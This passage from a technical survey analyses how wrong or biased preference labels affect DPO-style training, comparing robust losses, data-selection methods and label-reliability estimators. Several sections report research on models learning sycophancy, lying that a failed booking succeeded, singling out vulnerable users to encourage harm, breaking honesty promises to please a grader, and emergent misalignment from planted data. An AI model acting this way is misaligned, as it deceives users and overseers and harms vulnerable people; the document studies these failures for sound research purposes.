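When raters share a bias, a model can learn their mistake as a rule. The wrong labels then have low losses, and the correct ones look like errors. A loss that emphasizes misranked pairs gives the correct labels extra weight, though often not enough to correct the model, while one that ignores misranked pairs mostly discards those labels.

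### When most of the labels are wrong

Suppose users show a model weak business plans and ask for its opinion. In each preference pair, one response praises the plan and the other points out its main flaw. The critical response is always better, but 70 percent of the labels favor the flattering one.

Let m be the margin by which the model favors flattery. DPO's average push toward flattery is

0.7 · σ(−m) − 0.3 · σ(m) = 0.7 − σ(m)

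The net gradient reaches zero at a margin of about 0.85. At that point, each label for flattery has a loss of 0.36 and each label for criticism has a loss of 1.20. DPO gives each label for criticism more than twice as much weight in the gradient, but the labels for flattery outnumber them by more than two to one, so the trained model still prefers flattery.

The same calculation gives the final confidence in flattery, σ(m), for other losses:

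| Loss | Confidence that flattery is better |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 60% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 62% |
| DPO | 70% |
| rDPO or UDPO, ε = 0.2 | 83% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 95% |
| Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO at its default | approaches 100% |

All of these losses follow the majority of the labels, so none ranks the critical response first. Emphasizing errors weakens the bias slightly. Most of the robust losses strengthen it, because they treat the correct 30 percent of labels as noise. A filter that dropped the 30 percent of pairs with the highest loss would leave only wrong labels.

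Even DPO's 70 percent can lead to nearly constant flattery. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.85 multiplies the reference model's odds of writing the flattering response rather than the critical one by about 4,800. If the reference model was equally likely to write either, the trained model would almost never write the critical one.

Ignoring errors can still help if the model has already learned from other data that criticism is better than flattery. If it favors criticism by a margin of 4, it misranks the pairs whose labels favor flattery. The sigmoid loss gives those pairs far less weight than DPO does, so the model learns the bias much more slowly.

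### What raters favor

A 70 percent majority for flattery would be unusual across a whole dataset, but perhaps not for some kinds of claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three sets of human comparisons validated the user's claims. The grader agreed with human judgments on about 92 percent of test items. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

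| Dataset | More validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Part of the overall gap is justified, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A model could still learn from those pairs that agreement itself earns a reward.

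The 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, are worrying. They come from comparisons involving moral or interpersonal claims that the user got wrong. If ties were as common in these comparisons as in the rest of the dataset, the more validating response won about 74 percent of those that weren't ties. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the preference leaned slightly the other way. Raters' preference for flattery therefore depends on who they are and what they think their job is.

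Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since someone with a misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets differ in too many other ways.

The same paper tested how public reward models score agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers optimized harder against the reward model, by sampling more responses and keeping the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on the questions where the reward already favored it and less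 common on the others.

Their theory also shows that flattery can win most comparisons and still earn a lower reward than correction. When the Bradley-Terry model fits and optimization is weak, the reward depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose flattery wins 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. Its average log-odds are then slightly negative, so the reward favors correction, because the strong rejection in one pairing outweighs the mild preference in the other nine.

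Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that Gemma, a Google model, gave based on written principles discouraging sycophancy. The fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward was a weighted sum of named behaviors, the researchers could see the problem and prevent undesirable behaviors from getting a positive weight.

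Another shared bias is a preference for longer responses. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes labelers who choose the longer response because it seems more informative, whatever its content. Language-model judges such as GPT-4o also have this bias.

### Learning which users to exploit

Feedback can be good on average and still teach a model to harm a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give honest reports of the error low ratings, and the model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded.

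In another setting, users talked about personal problems, such as being tempted by drugs. Some gave high ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

The simulation made this fairly easy, because the descriptions of the vulnerable users implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to tell apart. But as with the self-harm labels in the previous section, a low overall noise rate could hide the problem, because the bad ratings come from so few users.

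Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety data and using language models to filter out problematic conversations. Filtering worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Letting a model overrule its supervisor

A model that knows better than its raters could, in principle, learn what they were aiming at without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models to label data for much larger ones. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

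gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25 percent of the gap on 22 language tasks. An added "confidence loss" raised this to nearly 80 percent. The combined loss is

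(1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own verdict)

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and the student's own verdict is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training.

This is equivalent to training on a blend of the two answers. When the supervisor gives a firm label and the student disagrees, a blend with α = 0.75 gives the supervisor's answer a probability of only 25 percent, so the push toward that answer is 0.25 − σ(m). At a margin of m = −4, the push is 0.23, compared with 0.98 in ordinary training. The push falls to zero at a margin of about −1.1 and is negative between −1.1 and 0, where it moves the student further from the supervisor. The student can therefore keep disagreeing with about 75 percent confidence. The sigmoid loss weakens the push of a contradicted label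 but never reverses it.

The method worked less well elsewhere. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it required a rough estimate of how the correct answers divide between yes and no. On the test closest to preference training, which used data for ChatGPT's reward models, ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. A different method, which first trained the student on the text of the data without labels, did best on that task. Burns and colleagues also tried a standard noise-robust loss and found no improvement over cross-entropy, though they didn't tune it carefully.

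On the ChatGPT data, large student models trained by weak supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. This suggests that even a short training run can teach a model errors that recur across many labels.

Results also depended on whether the errors followed a pattern the student could learn. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, a student with enough data became much more accurate than its labels. The student barely improved on equally accurate labels from supervisors whose predictions it could reproduce exactly.

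The most extreme test added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the model could copy it directly. Ordinary training recovered 0.2 percent of the gap and the confidence loss recovered 4.6 percent, with an uncertainty of about 11 points. On the original tasks, the figures were around 20 and 80 percent.

Flattery resembles this last case. When users state their opinion in the prompt, a model can use it to predict which answer a biased rater will favor. So although the confidence loss worked on errors made by small models, that is weak evidence that it would overcome a human preference for agreement.

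Later work supports the view that the student needs knowledge its supervisor lacks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from their supervisor's. They also found that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, which could leave fewer mistakes that one model can correct in another.

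A mismatch between the supervisor's data and the student's can also prevent the student from improving. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows appear in pastures and most camels in deserts. If the proportion of unusual backgrounds differs between the two datasets, the student may fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited data. Retraining the student with a noise-robust loss on the examples it was most confident about improved the results across ten pairs of models. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), however, proves that in its setting, training on biased labels doesn't converge to the right answer.

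A model's confidence is also an unreliable guide to when it should overrule a label. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to learn which weak labels to trust, points out that models are often highly confident in fluent but incorrect answers on complex tasks.

### Siding with the grader

Letting a model overrule its supervisor makes sense only if the model disagrees because of its judgment about the right answer. Reinforcement learning can instead teach a model to predict what the grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had no safety training.

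Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
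|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate even before reading any documents. But documents about honesty nearly eliminated the behavior when they attributed the preference for honesty to the grader. On 14 coding tests of less loaded choices, such as quotation mark style, later versions also chose what the grader preferred more often, though the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

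These versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often released models behave this way. But the results do undermine the rule in the earlier section on noise rates, which uses a model's confident disagreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong. A model that has learned to predict the grader will also predict the grader's mistakes. Its loss on those labels will be low, and testing it on more labels from the same grader won't reveal the problem.

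### Planted data

Robust losses assume that wrong labels are a minority for every kind of prompt, but planted labels can be a tiny share of a dataset and still make up all the labels for one kind.

Experiments show that the amount of harmful training data is a poor predictor of the damage it does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Training on one selected 5 percent of the examples (about 300) produced misaligned answers up to 60 percent of the time, compared with only 20 percent for a different 5 percent.

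They chose the examples by influence, an estimate of how much each one contributes to a behavior, and checked the estimates by retraining. After training on a full set of bad career advice, about 45 percent of answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. An example's loss predicted its influence poorly, which is a problem for any method that uses loss to decide which examples to discount.

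Adding clean data can make planted data more harmful. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some harmful examples had little effect on Qwen3-8B when it trained on them alone. Under one instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, that rate rose to 15.7 percent. The rate under an ordinary instruction didn't change, so a routine test would have missed the increase.

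In both studies, the models learned to imitate responses, so the size of these effects in preference training is unknown. But Clarke and colleagues' result is a good reason to test a model trained on the full mixture, even if each data source looked harmless when tested separately.

### Judgments with different errors

More labels from the same raters would leave the business-plan example at 70 to 30, but labels from people who make different mistakes could reverse the majority. Suppose experts favor the flattering response only 20 percent of the time. If they provide as many labels as the original raters, the share favoring flattery falls to 45 percent, and every loss in the first table then ranks the critical response first. If the second group instead favors flattery 60 percent of the time, the combined share is still 65 percent.

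In this example, the expert labels need more than two-thirds of the total weight of the original ones to change the majority. Few developers can afford that many, but a small trusted set can help find the biased labels. Min and colleagues did this with an influence score for each training pair:

influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_pair

Here g_pair is the gradient of the loss on the pair, g_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive score means giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted set. A pair can get a high score even if its loss is low, so this method can find errors that the model has already learned.

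Min and colleagues tested the influence score on 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs, changing 6.6 percent of the labels to favor longer responses in one experiment and 4.2 percent to favor sycophantic ones in another. The score detected the changed labels better than GPT-4o or methods that look for outliers, using only 171 trusted pairs in the sycophancy experiment. Human annotators also checked 100 pairs that the score had flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be mislabeled. However, the researchers had designed each trusted set around a bias they already suspected, and a set that doesn't cover a bias is unlikely to expose it.

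A developer who can recognize the bias can also subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. In the business-plan example, the penalty would be 0.85, which cancels flattery's advantage in reward. The model would stay as flattering as it was before training. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false and whether a response agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues proved that this is the smallest correction that works, but didn't train a model with it.

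Language models can provide a cheap second opinion, but several models may add little to one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges err on the same preference pairs. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Ten judges based on five open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs in a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from three different companies, together they were worth only about 1.4 judges.

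Shared errors also mislead developers who use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers.

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models, with a correlation of about 0.07. On 300 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a majority vote of six leading models and five open ones was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the three leading models from different companies. On the general benchmark, those three models were right more often than the larger group, at 93.3 percent compared with 91.5 percent. Adding judges that make different errors therefore helps only if those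 judges are accurate enough.

Even the safety result depends on the labels used as the answer key. Some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are doubtful, like the one in the license-plate example, and if three judges all correctly reject a bad label, the calculation counts that as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

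## How can a wrong label be told from a hard example?

A high loss on a preference pair shows that the model and the label disagree, but not which of them is right. Telling a flipped label from a hard example requires information beyond that loss, such as labels that people have checked or predictions from a model that wasn't trained on the pair.

### Reducible loss

Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 that uses a second model, trained on a separate set of examples:

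reducible loss = loss under the current model − loss under the second model

Suppose a model has a margin of −2 on each of three pairs, so each pair has a DPO loss of 2.13 and a weight of 0.88. A second model, trained on a few thousand carefully checked pairs, gives the same pairs margins of +2, −2.5 and −2.1.

| Pair | Current loss | Loss under the second model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
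| Hard, with a correct label | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Flipped label | 2.13 | 2.58 | −0.45 |
| Hard, with a correct label, but unlike anything in the checked set | 2.13 | 2.22 | −0.09 |

Training that favors pairs with a high reducible loss would emphasize the first pair and skip the flipped one. It would also skip pairs the model has already learned, because a loss of 0.05 can't fall by more than 0.05. Mindermann and colleagues trained a model this way on a large collection of clothing photos from the web. It reached higher accuracy than a model trained in random order, in 18 times fewer steps.

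The third pair shows the method's weakness. Its label is correct, but the second model learned nothing about requests of that kind, so the pair looks much like one with a flipped label. A checked set can help tell hard examples from wrong labels only for the kinds of example it covers.

### Dropping the hardest half

A developer without a checked set can split the training data instead. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one random half of a dataset, measured its loss on the other half, then swapped the halves. They did this three times and averaged the losses for each pair. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains a fresh model only on the pairs with the lowest held-out loss, usually the easiest half.

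Held-out loss is more informative than training loss because a model can't have memorized the label of a pair it never saw. But the held-out labels come from the same source as the training labels, so a high held-out loss means only that a label conflicts with what the model learned from the rest of the dataset.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficulty is a real property of a pair, because different models learn pairs in a similar order. They followed 300 test pairs through 40 training runs with four models and recorded when each pair's margin rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The order was similar across runs, and its correlation with held-out loss was about 0.93. But flipped labels would be just as consistent, because any model that learns from mostly correct labels will contradict the same wrong ones every time.

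Leaving out the hard pairs helped a great deal on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates against versions of GPT-4.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO after a reward model flipped suspect labels | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.9 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 |
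| Llama-3 8B, DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3 8B, DPO after a reward model flipped suspect labels | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs. Some of the gain may also come from longer responses, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge Selective DPO tends to favor.

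A later test fits that suspicion. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, with GPT-4.1 as judge, found that Llama-3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval before correcting for length was 30.4 percent under Selective DPO and 16.8 percent under DPO. After the correction, Selective DPO was slightly behind, at 8.9 percent against 9.4. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3, Selective DPO won only 1.1 percent of comparisons before the correction, against 20.3 percent for DPO. A rate that low probably means the run went wrong, but it also suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

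Selective DPO can also weaken a model's skills by removing hard pairs. Mistral's score on school math problems was 40.7 percent before preference training, 30.4 after DPO and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues blame the missing math examples and a change in style, because the model often gave a correct answer in conversational form when the test required a fixed format. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the score to 28.6.

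### Are the hardest pairs mislabeled?

Gao and colleagues say the hardest pairs mostly exceed the model's ability and that label errors aren't the main problem. To test this, they reversed the labels on the hardest 40 percent of Argilla-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels hadn't caused the fall.

The test can't support that conclusion, because reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. The hardest 40 percent is about 2,800 pairs. If 30 percent of those had flipped labels, the reversal would have corrected 840 labels and spoiled 1,960. Training would have gone worse even if the 840 wrong labels had caused all of the original damage. The result therefore rules out only an error rate above 20 percent of the entire dataset.

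The experiment with the reward model is better evidence because it reversed only the labels that looked wrong. Its gains were less than a point on every measure in the table. But a reward model also makes mistakes, and it may miss the errors the original judge made.

The strongest argument for the ability explanation comes from model size. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 on Argilla-7k, going from easy pairs to hard ones, and estimated that performance peaked at 64 percent of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71 percent for the 7-billion and 81 percent for the 14-billion. A flipped label doesn't become correct when the model gets bigger, so the pairs between 64 and 81 percent seem to be hard but correctly labeled.

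However, each size of model used its own ranking, and a larger model may rank examples better. Suppose 15 percent of the labels are flipped. If the small model spreads those pairs across the last 36 percent of its ranking and the large model places them all in the last 19 percent, training starts to suffer at 64 percent for the small model and 81 percent for the large one. The same pattern would therefore appear even if the flipped labels caused all the harm. Training models of every size on one shared ranking would separate the two explanations.

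The difficult pairs appear to include both wrong labels and hard examples. Gao and colleagues printed three examples from Argilla-7k at each of three difficulty levels. Those near the 60 percent mark had correct labels but required skill, such as adding an eight-digit number to a fifteen-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. The researchers judged two of the three hardest examples to be mislabeled. In one of these, the user asks for punctuation, and the preferred response adds a long, unwanted description of the Alaskan coast.

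The other mislabeled pair gets a high held-out loss because its label goes against a pattern in the rest of the data. In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is in gushing baby talk, full of giggles and bounces. In the mislabeled pair, a response in a similar style beats a plain "Yes." A model that has learned from the other pairs to avoid this style will strongly predict the opposite label, which is correct here. But a correct label that went against a common pattern would get a high loss for the same reason.

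Nine examples are too few to estimate how common each case is. On this evidence, moderately hard pairs are often worth keeping, while the hardest include many errors. Relabeling a few hundred of the hardest pairs would give a better estimate.

### Why Qi and colleagues found the opposite

Qi and colleagues trained on the tenth of the data where a selecting model disagreed most strongly with the labels, and got better results than with a random tenth. Selective DPO discards those pairs. Both methods rank pairs by the same quantity, because the held-out loss that Selective DPO uses, −log σ(m), is highest where the margin m is most negative.

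The two studies use margins from different models. Gao and colleagues selected pairs with a model that had the same starting point as the final model and was trained on the other half of the same data. Qi and colleagues used a different model that had already been through preference training, so pairs that were hard for it may have been easy for the model they then trained. In line with this, Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited less from a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than from its own. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, though, because they also found that quite different models learn pairs in a similar order.

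The data may matter more. Keeping the contradicted labels in a dataset should help if most of them are correct, and dropping them should help if many are flipped. UltraFeedback is the only dataset both teams used, and their results conflict only mildly there, since the tenth of the data that Qi and colleagues kept did about as well as the full set. Their clearest gain over full data was on the Skywork pairs, which may contain fewer errors.

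The two teams also made different comparisons. One compared training on a hard tenth of the pairs with training on a random tenth, and the other compared training on an easy half with training on the full dataset. A small number of hard pairs could help in a short run and hurt in a long one, so both results could be correct. An experiment could settle this by applying both selection rules to the same data and model while varying how many pairs each rule keeps.

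### Pairs of medium influence

The most useful pairs may lie between these extremes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, scored each pair by its influence on a validation set:

influence = G · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the pair and G is the average gradient on the validation set. A positive score means that a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. (The influence score that Min and colleagues used to find biased labels has the opposite sign, so there a positive score marks a harmful pair.)

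The researchers trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, divided the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training on each third separately. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs and made the average margin negative, as would happen if many of those labels were wrong or arbitrary. With the highest third, the average margin kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose. The models became extremely confident on a few kinds of pair and got worse on many others. Only training on the middle third steadily improved both measures.

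Surprisingly, the pairs that help validation most make poor training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the validation labels contain errors too, so an extreme score may reflect noise in G. If the error in the scores varies as much as the true scores do, the correlation between measured and true influence is only 0.71. This explains why the highest scores are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the middle is better, because noise can also move bad pairs into the middle. The experiment is more convincing evidence for choosing the middle than the derivation is.

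Computing influence exactly took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with one billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with the difference between the current model's loss and that of a model trained on the validation set. This has the same form as reducible loss, and a short calculation shows why it approximates influence. If the second model is one small training step of size s away from the current one, its parameters are θ − s · G. Its loss on the pair is then roughly

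loss(θ) − s · G · g

so the difference between the two losses is s · G · g, which is proportional to influence. The approximation took five minutes.

Mindermann and colleagues recommended training on examples with the highest values of this difference, while Zhang and colleagues recommended the middle values. They may disagree because they scored examples at different times. Reducible loss uses the current model's loss at every step, so a pair drops out once the model has learned it. Zhang and colleagues scored the pairs once and then trained on a fixed set, so the model could keep growing more confident on pairs it had already learned.

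The final method keeps pairs in the middle range for both the loss difference and the model's own margin. These pairs made up 52 to 64 percent of the data. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B against the same model before preference training.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Random 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4 scores | 80.6 | 81.1 |
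| 64% chosen by a reward model | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| 64% of medium value for this model | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| The 36% that the method dropped | 64.3 | 61.2 |

Even the dropped pairs made the model better than it was before preference training, so they were less useful than the others but not harmful overall. An ordinary reward model, which had no information about the model in training, also provided more than half of the gain over the full dataset.

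Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the value of a pair depends on the model. The pairs selected for two models overlapped more when the models came from the same family. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but lowered Qwen3-8B's win rate on one test from 62 to 52 percent. That test has only 80 prompts, so the drop could be due to chance.

The validation set was a fifth of UltraFeedback, with labels from the same source as the training data. It can expose random flips because they cancel out in the average gradient G. But if GPT-4 made a systematic error throughout the dataset, pairs that repeat the error would have a positive influence and correct pairs would have a negative one.

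### When the two responses are nearly equal

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* keeps difficult pairs but trains on them differently. It counts a pair as difficult if a language-model judge gave the two responses nearly equal scores. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs had a score gap below 0.5. The paper's method, MixDPO, uses DPO on the other pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then trains the model simply to imitate the preferred response in each difficult pair.

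This makes sense if both responses are good. When their scores are nearly equal, the label may be close to random, and DPO would learn to make a response less probable even though it is about as good as the winner. Imitation only makes the winner more probable, so it avoids the earlier problem of DPO making both responses less probable. A flipped label then does little harm, because the model imitates a response of nearly the same quality.

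With Llama-3 8B, MixDPO had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 9.4 percent for DPO. Imitating the preferred responses in difficult pairs also gave a higher corrected win rate than dropping those pairs. On Arena-Hard, though, MixDPO won 16.6 percent of comparisons and DPO won 20.4 percent. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 lowered MixDPO's corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 6.5 percent, and raising it to 1.5, which assigned about half the data to imitation, lowered it to 3.8 percent.

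MixDPO and Selective DPO mostly concern different pairs, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues divided their pairs into easy, medium and difficult by held-out loss and found that the gaps in GPT-4's scores overlapped heavily between the groups. A near-tie is often easy to recognize from the scores, and imitation is a reasonable way to use it. Imitation is riskier when the model strongly contradicts a pair with a clear winner, because if the label is flipped, the model would learn to copy the worse response.

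### Estimating the reliability of each label

Instead of dropping suspicious pairs, some methods estimate how likely each label is to be correct. *RE-PO* (2026) does this with expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting a model when some of the facts are hidden. For noisy labels, the procedure usually alternates between two steps:

1. Use the model's margins and each rater's estimated error rate to calculate the probability that each label is correct.
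2. Use those probabilities to train the model and to update the raters' error rates.

A rater's record can separate two pairs with the same loss. Suppose the model gives two labels a probability of 20 percent each, one from a rater who errs 5 percent of the time and one from a rater who errs 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the first label is correct with probability

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 83 percent

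The same calculation for the second rater gives 37 percent, so the first pair is probably a hard example and the second probably has a flipped label.

*RE-PO* proves that its procedure recovers the raters' true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated and training uses the full dataset at every step. Perfect calibration is a strong assumption, because the model is learning from the same doubtful labels. The method raised the AlpacaEval win rates of four preference-training algorithms by up to 7 percent.

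Another team, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), later tested it in *PLC-DPO* on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. On average it did slightly worse than plain DPO, winning 49.2 percent of comparisons. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback, the dataset in 21 of the combinations, has only one rater, GPT-4, so there are no differences in reliability to learn from.

PLC-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, distinguishes three states: clean, flipped and tied. It standardizes each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, then turns the result z into three scores:

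clean: log p_clean + z/τ

flipped: log p_flipped − z/τ

tied: log p_tied − |z|/τ′

The p values are starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how quickly the scores change with z. A softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the weights of three losses. The "clean" loss is DPO's, the "flipped" loss is DPO's with the label reversed, and the "tied" loss pushes the margin toward zero. With equal starting weights and τ = τ′ = 1, a pair with z = −2 puts 96 percent of the weight on "flipped" and 2 percent on each of the others.

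Subtracting the average can make the method treat weak agreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong. Suppose the average margin is 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a pair has a margin of 0.2. The model slightly agrees with the label, but z is −0.8, and with the same settings the pair gets a weight of 71 percent on "flipped". Other starting weights would change that figure, but the problem can remain.

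RW-DPO, the method by Luo and colleagues that discounts a label only when the model contradicts it strongly enough, divides by the spread of the margins without subtracting the average. It replaces UDPO's single noise rate with a separate reliability w for each label, so the probability of the recorded label is

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the label has no effect, and at w = 0 the label counts in reverse. A penalty on low values of w keeps most labels at exactly 1. At the settings Luo and colleagues used for language models, a pair two standard deviations against its label starts with a w of about 0.66, and no label's w fell below ½, so RW-DPO discounted suspicious labels without reversing any.

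### Do these methods find the flips?

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They flipped some of the labels at random so they could check which pairs each method corrected. They measured win rates against a model trained with DPO without the added flips.

| Labels flipped | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | Share of PLC-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | Share of RW-DPO's correction on flipped pairs |
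|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5 | 54.0 | 55.1 | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs exactly as often as random corrections would have, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO. Its performance in this experiment therefore probably didn't come from detecting these flips. PLC-DPO may have corrected some of GPT-4's errors in the original labels, which this count treats as correct, but a method that could detect those errors should have detected some of the added flips too.

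Cho and colleagues detected flipped labels more successfully in their own tests. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. Those figures would put about 38 percent of the correction on flipped pairs, well above chance. They added up the weights over the whole run, whereas Luo and colleagues calculated them from the final model. This may account for part of the difference.

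Reversing labels seems important to PLC-DPO. When Cho and colleagues removed the "flipped" state, the average win rate against DPO on four benchmarks fell from 59.0 to 51.6 percent. Removing the "tied" state lowered it only to 57.6 percent.

RW-DPO was better than chance at finding flipped labels, but far from accurate. It marked 30 to 31 percent of them as suspicious, along with 11 to 13 percent of the unflipped labels. At those rates, in 1,000 pairs with 200 flips, it would mark about 60 flipped labels and almost 100 unflipped ones. Language models' margins are a much poorer guide to flips than the margins in simulations, where the model had the right form and only clear-cut pairs had flips. In those simulations, the method found 95 percent of the flips and wrongly marked 0.8 percent of the other labels.

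### How much a single label can reveal

Better margin estimates would help only up to a point. Honest judges sometimes prefer the less popular response, so even a tester who knows the true margin m has at least a 1/(1 + e^|m|) chance of misjudging whether a label is flipped (see the section on noise rates). This bound is about e^(−|m|) for large margins.

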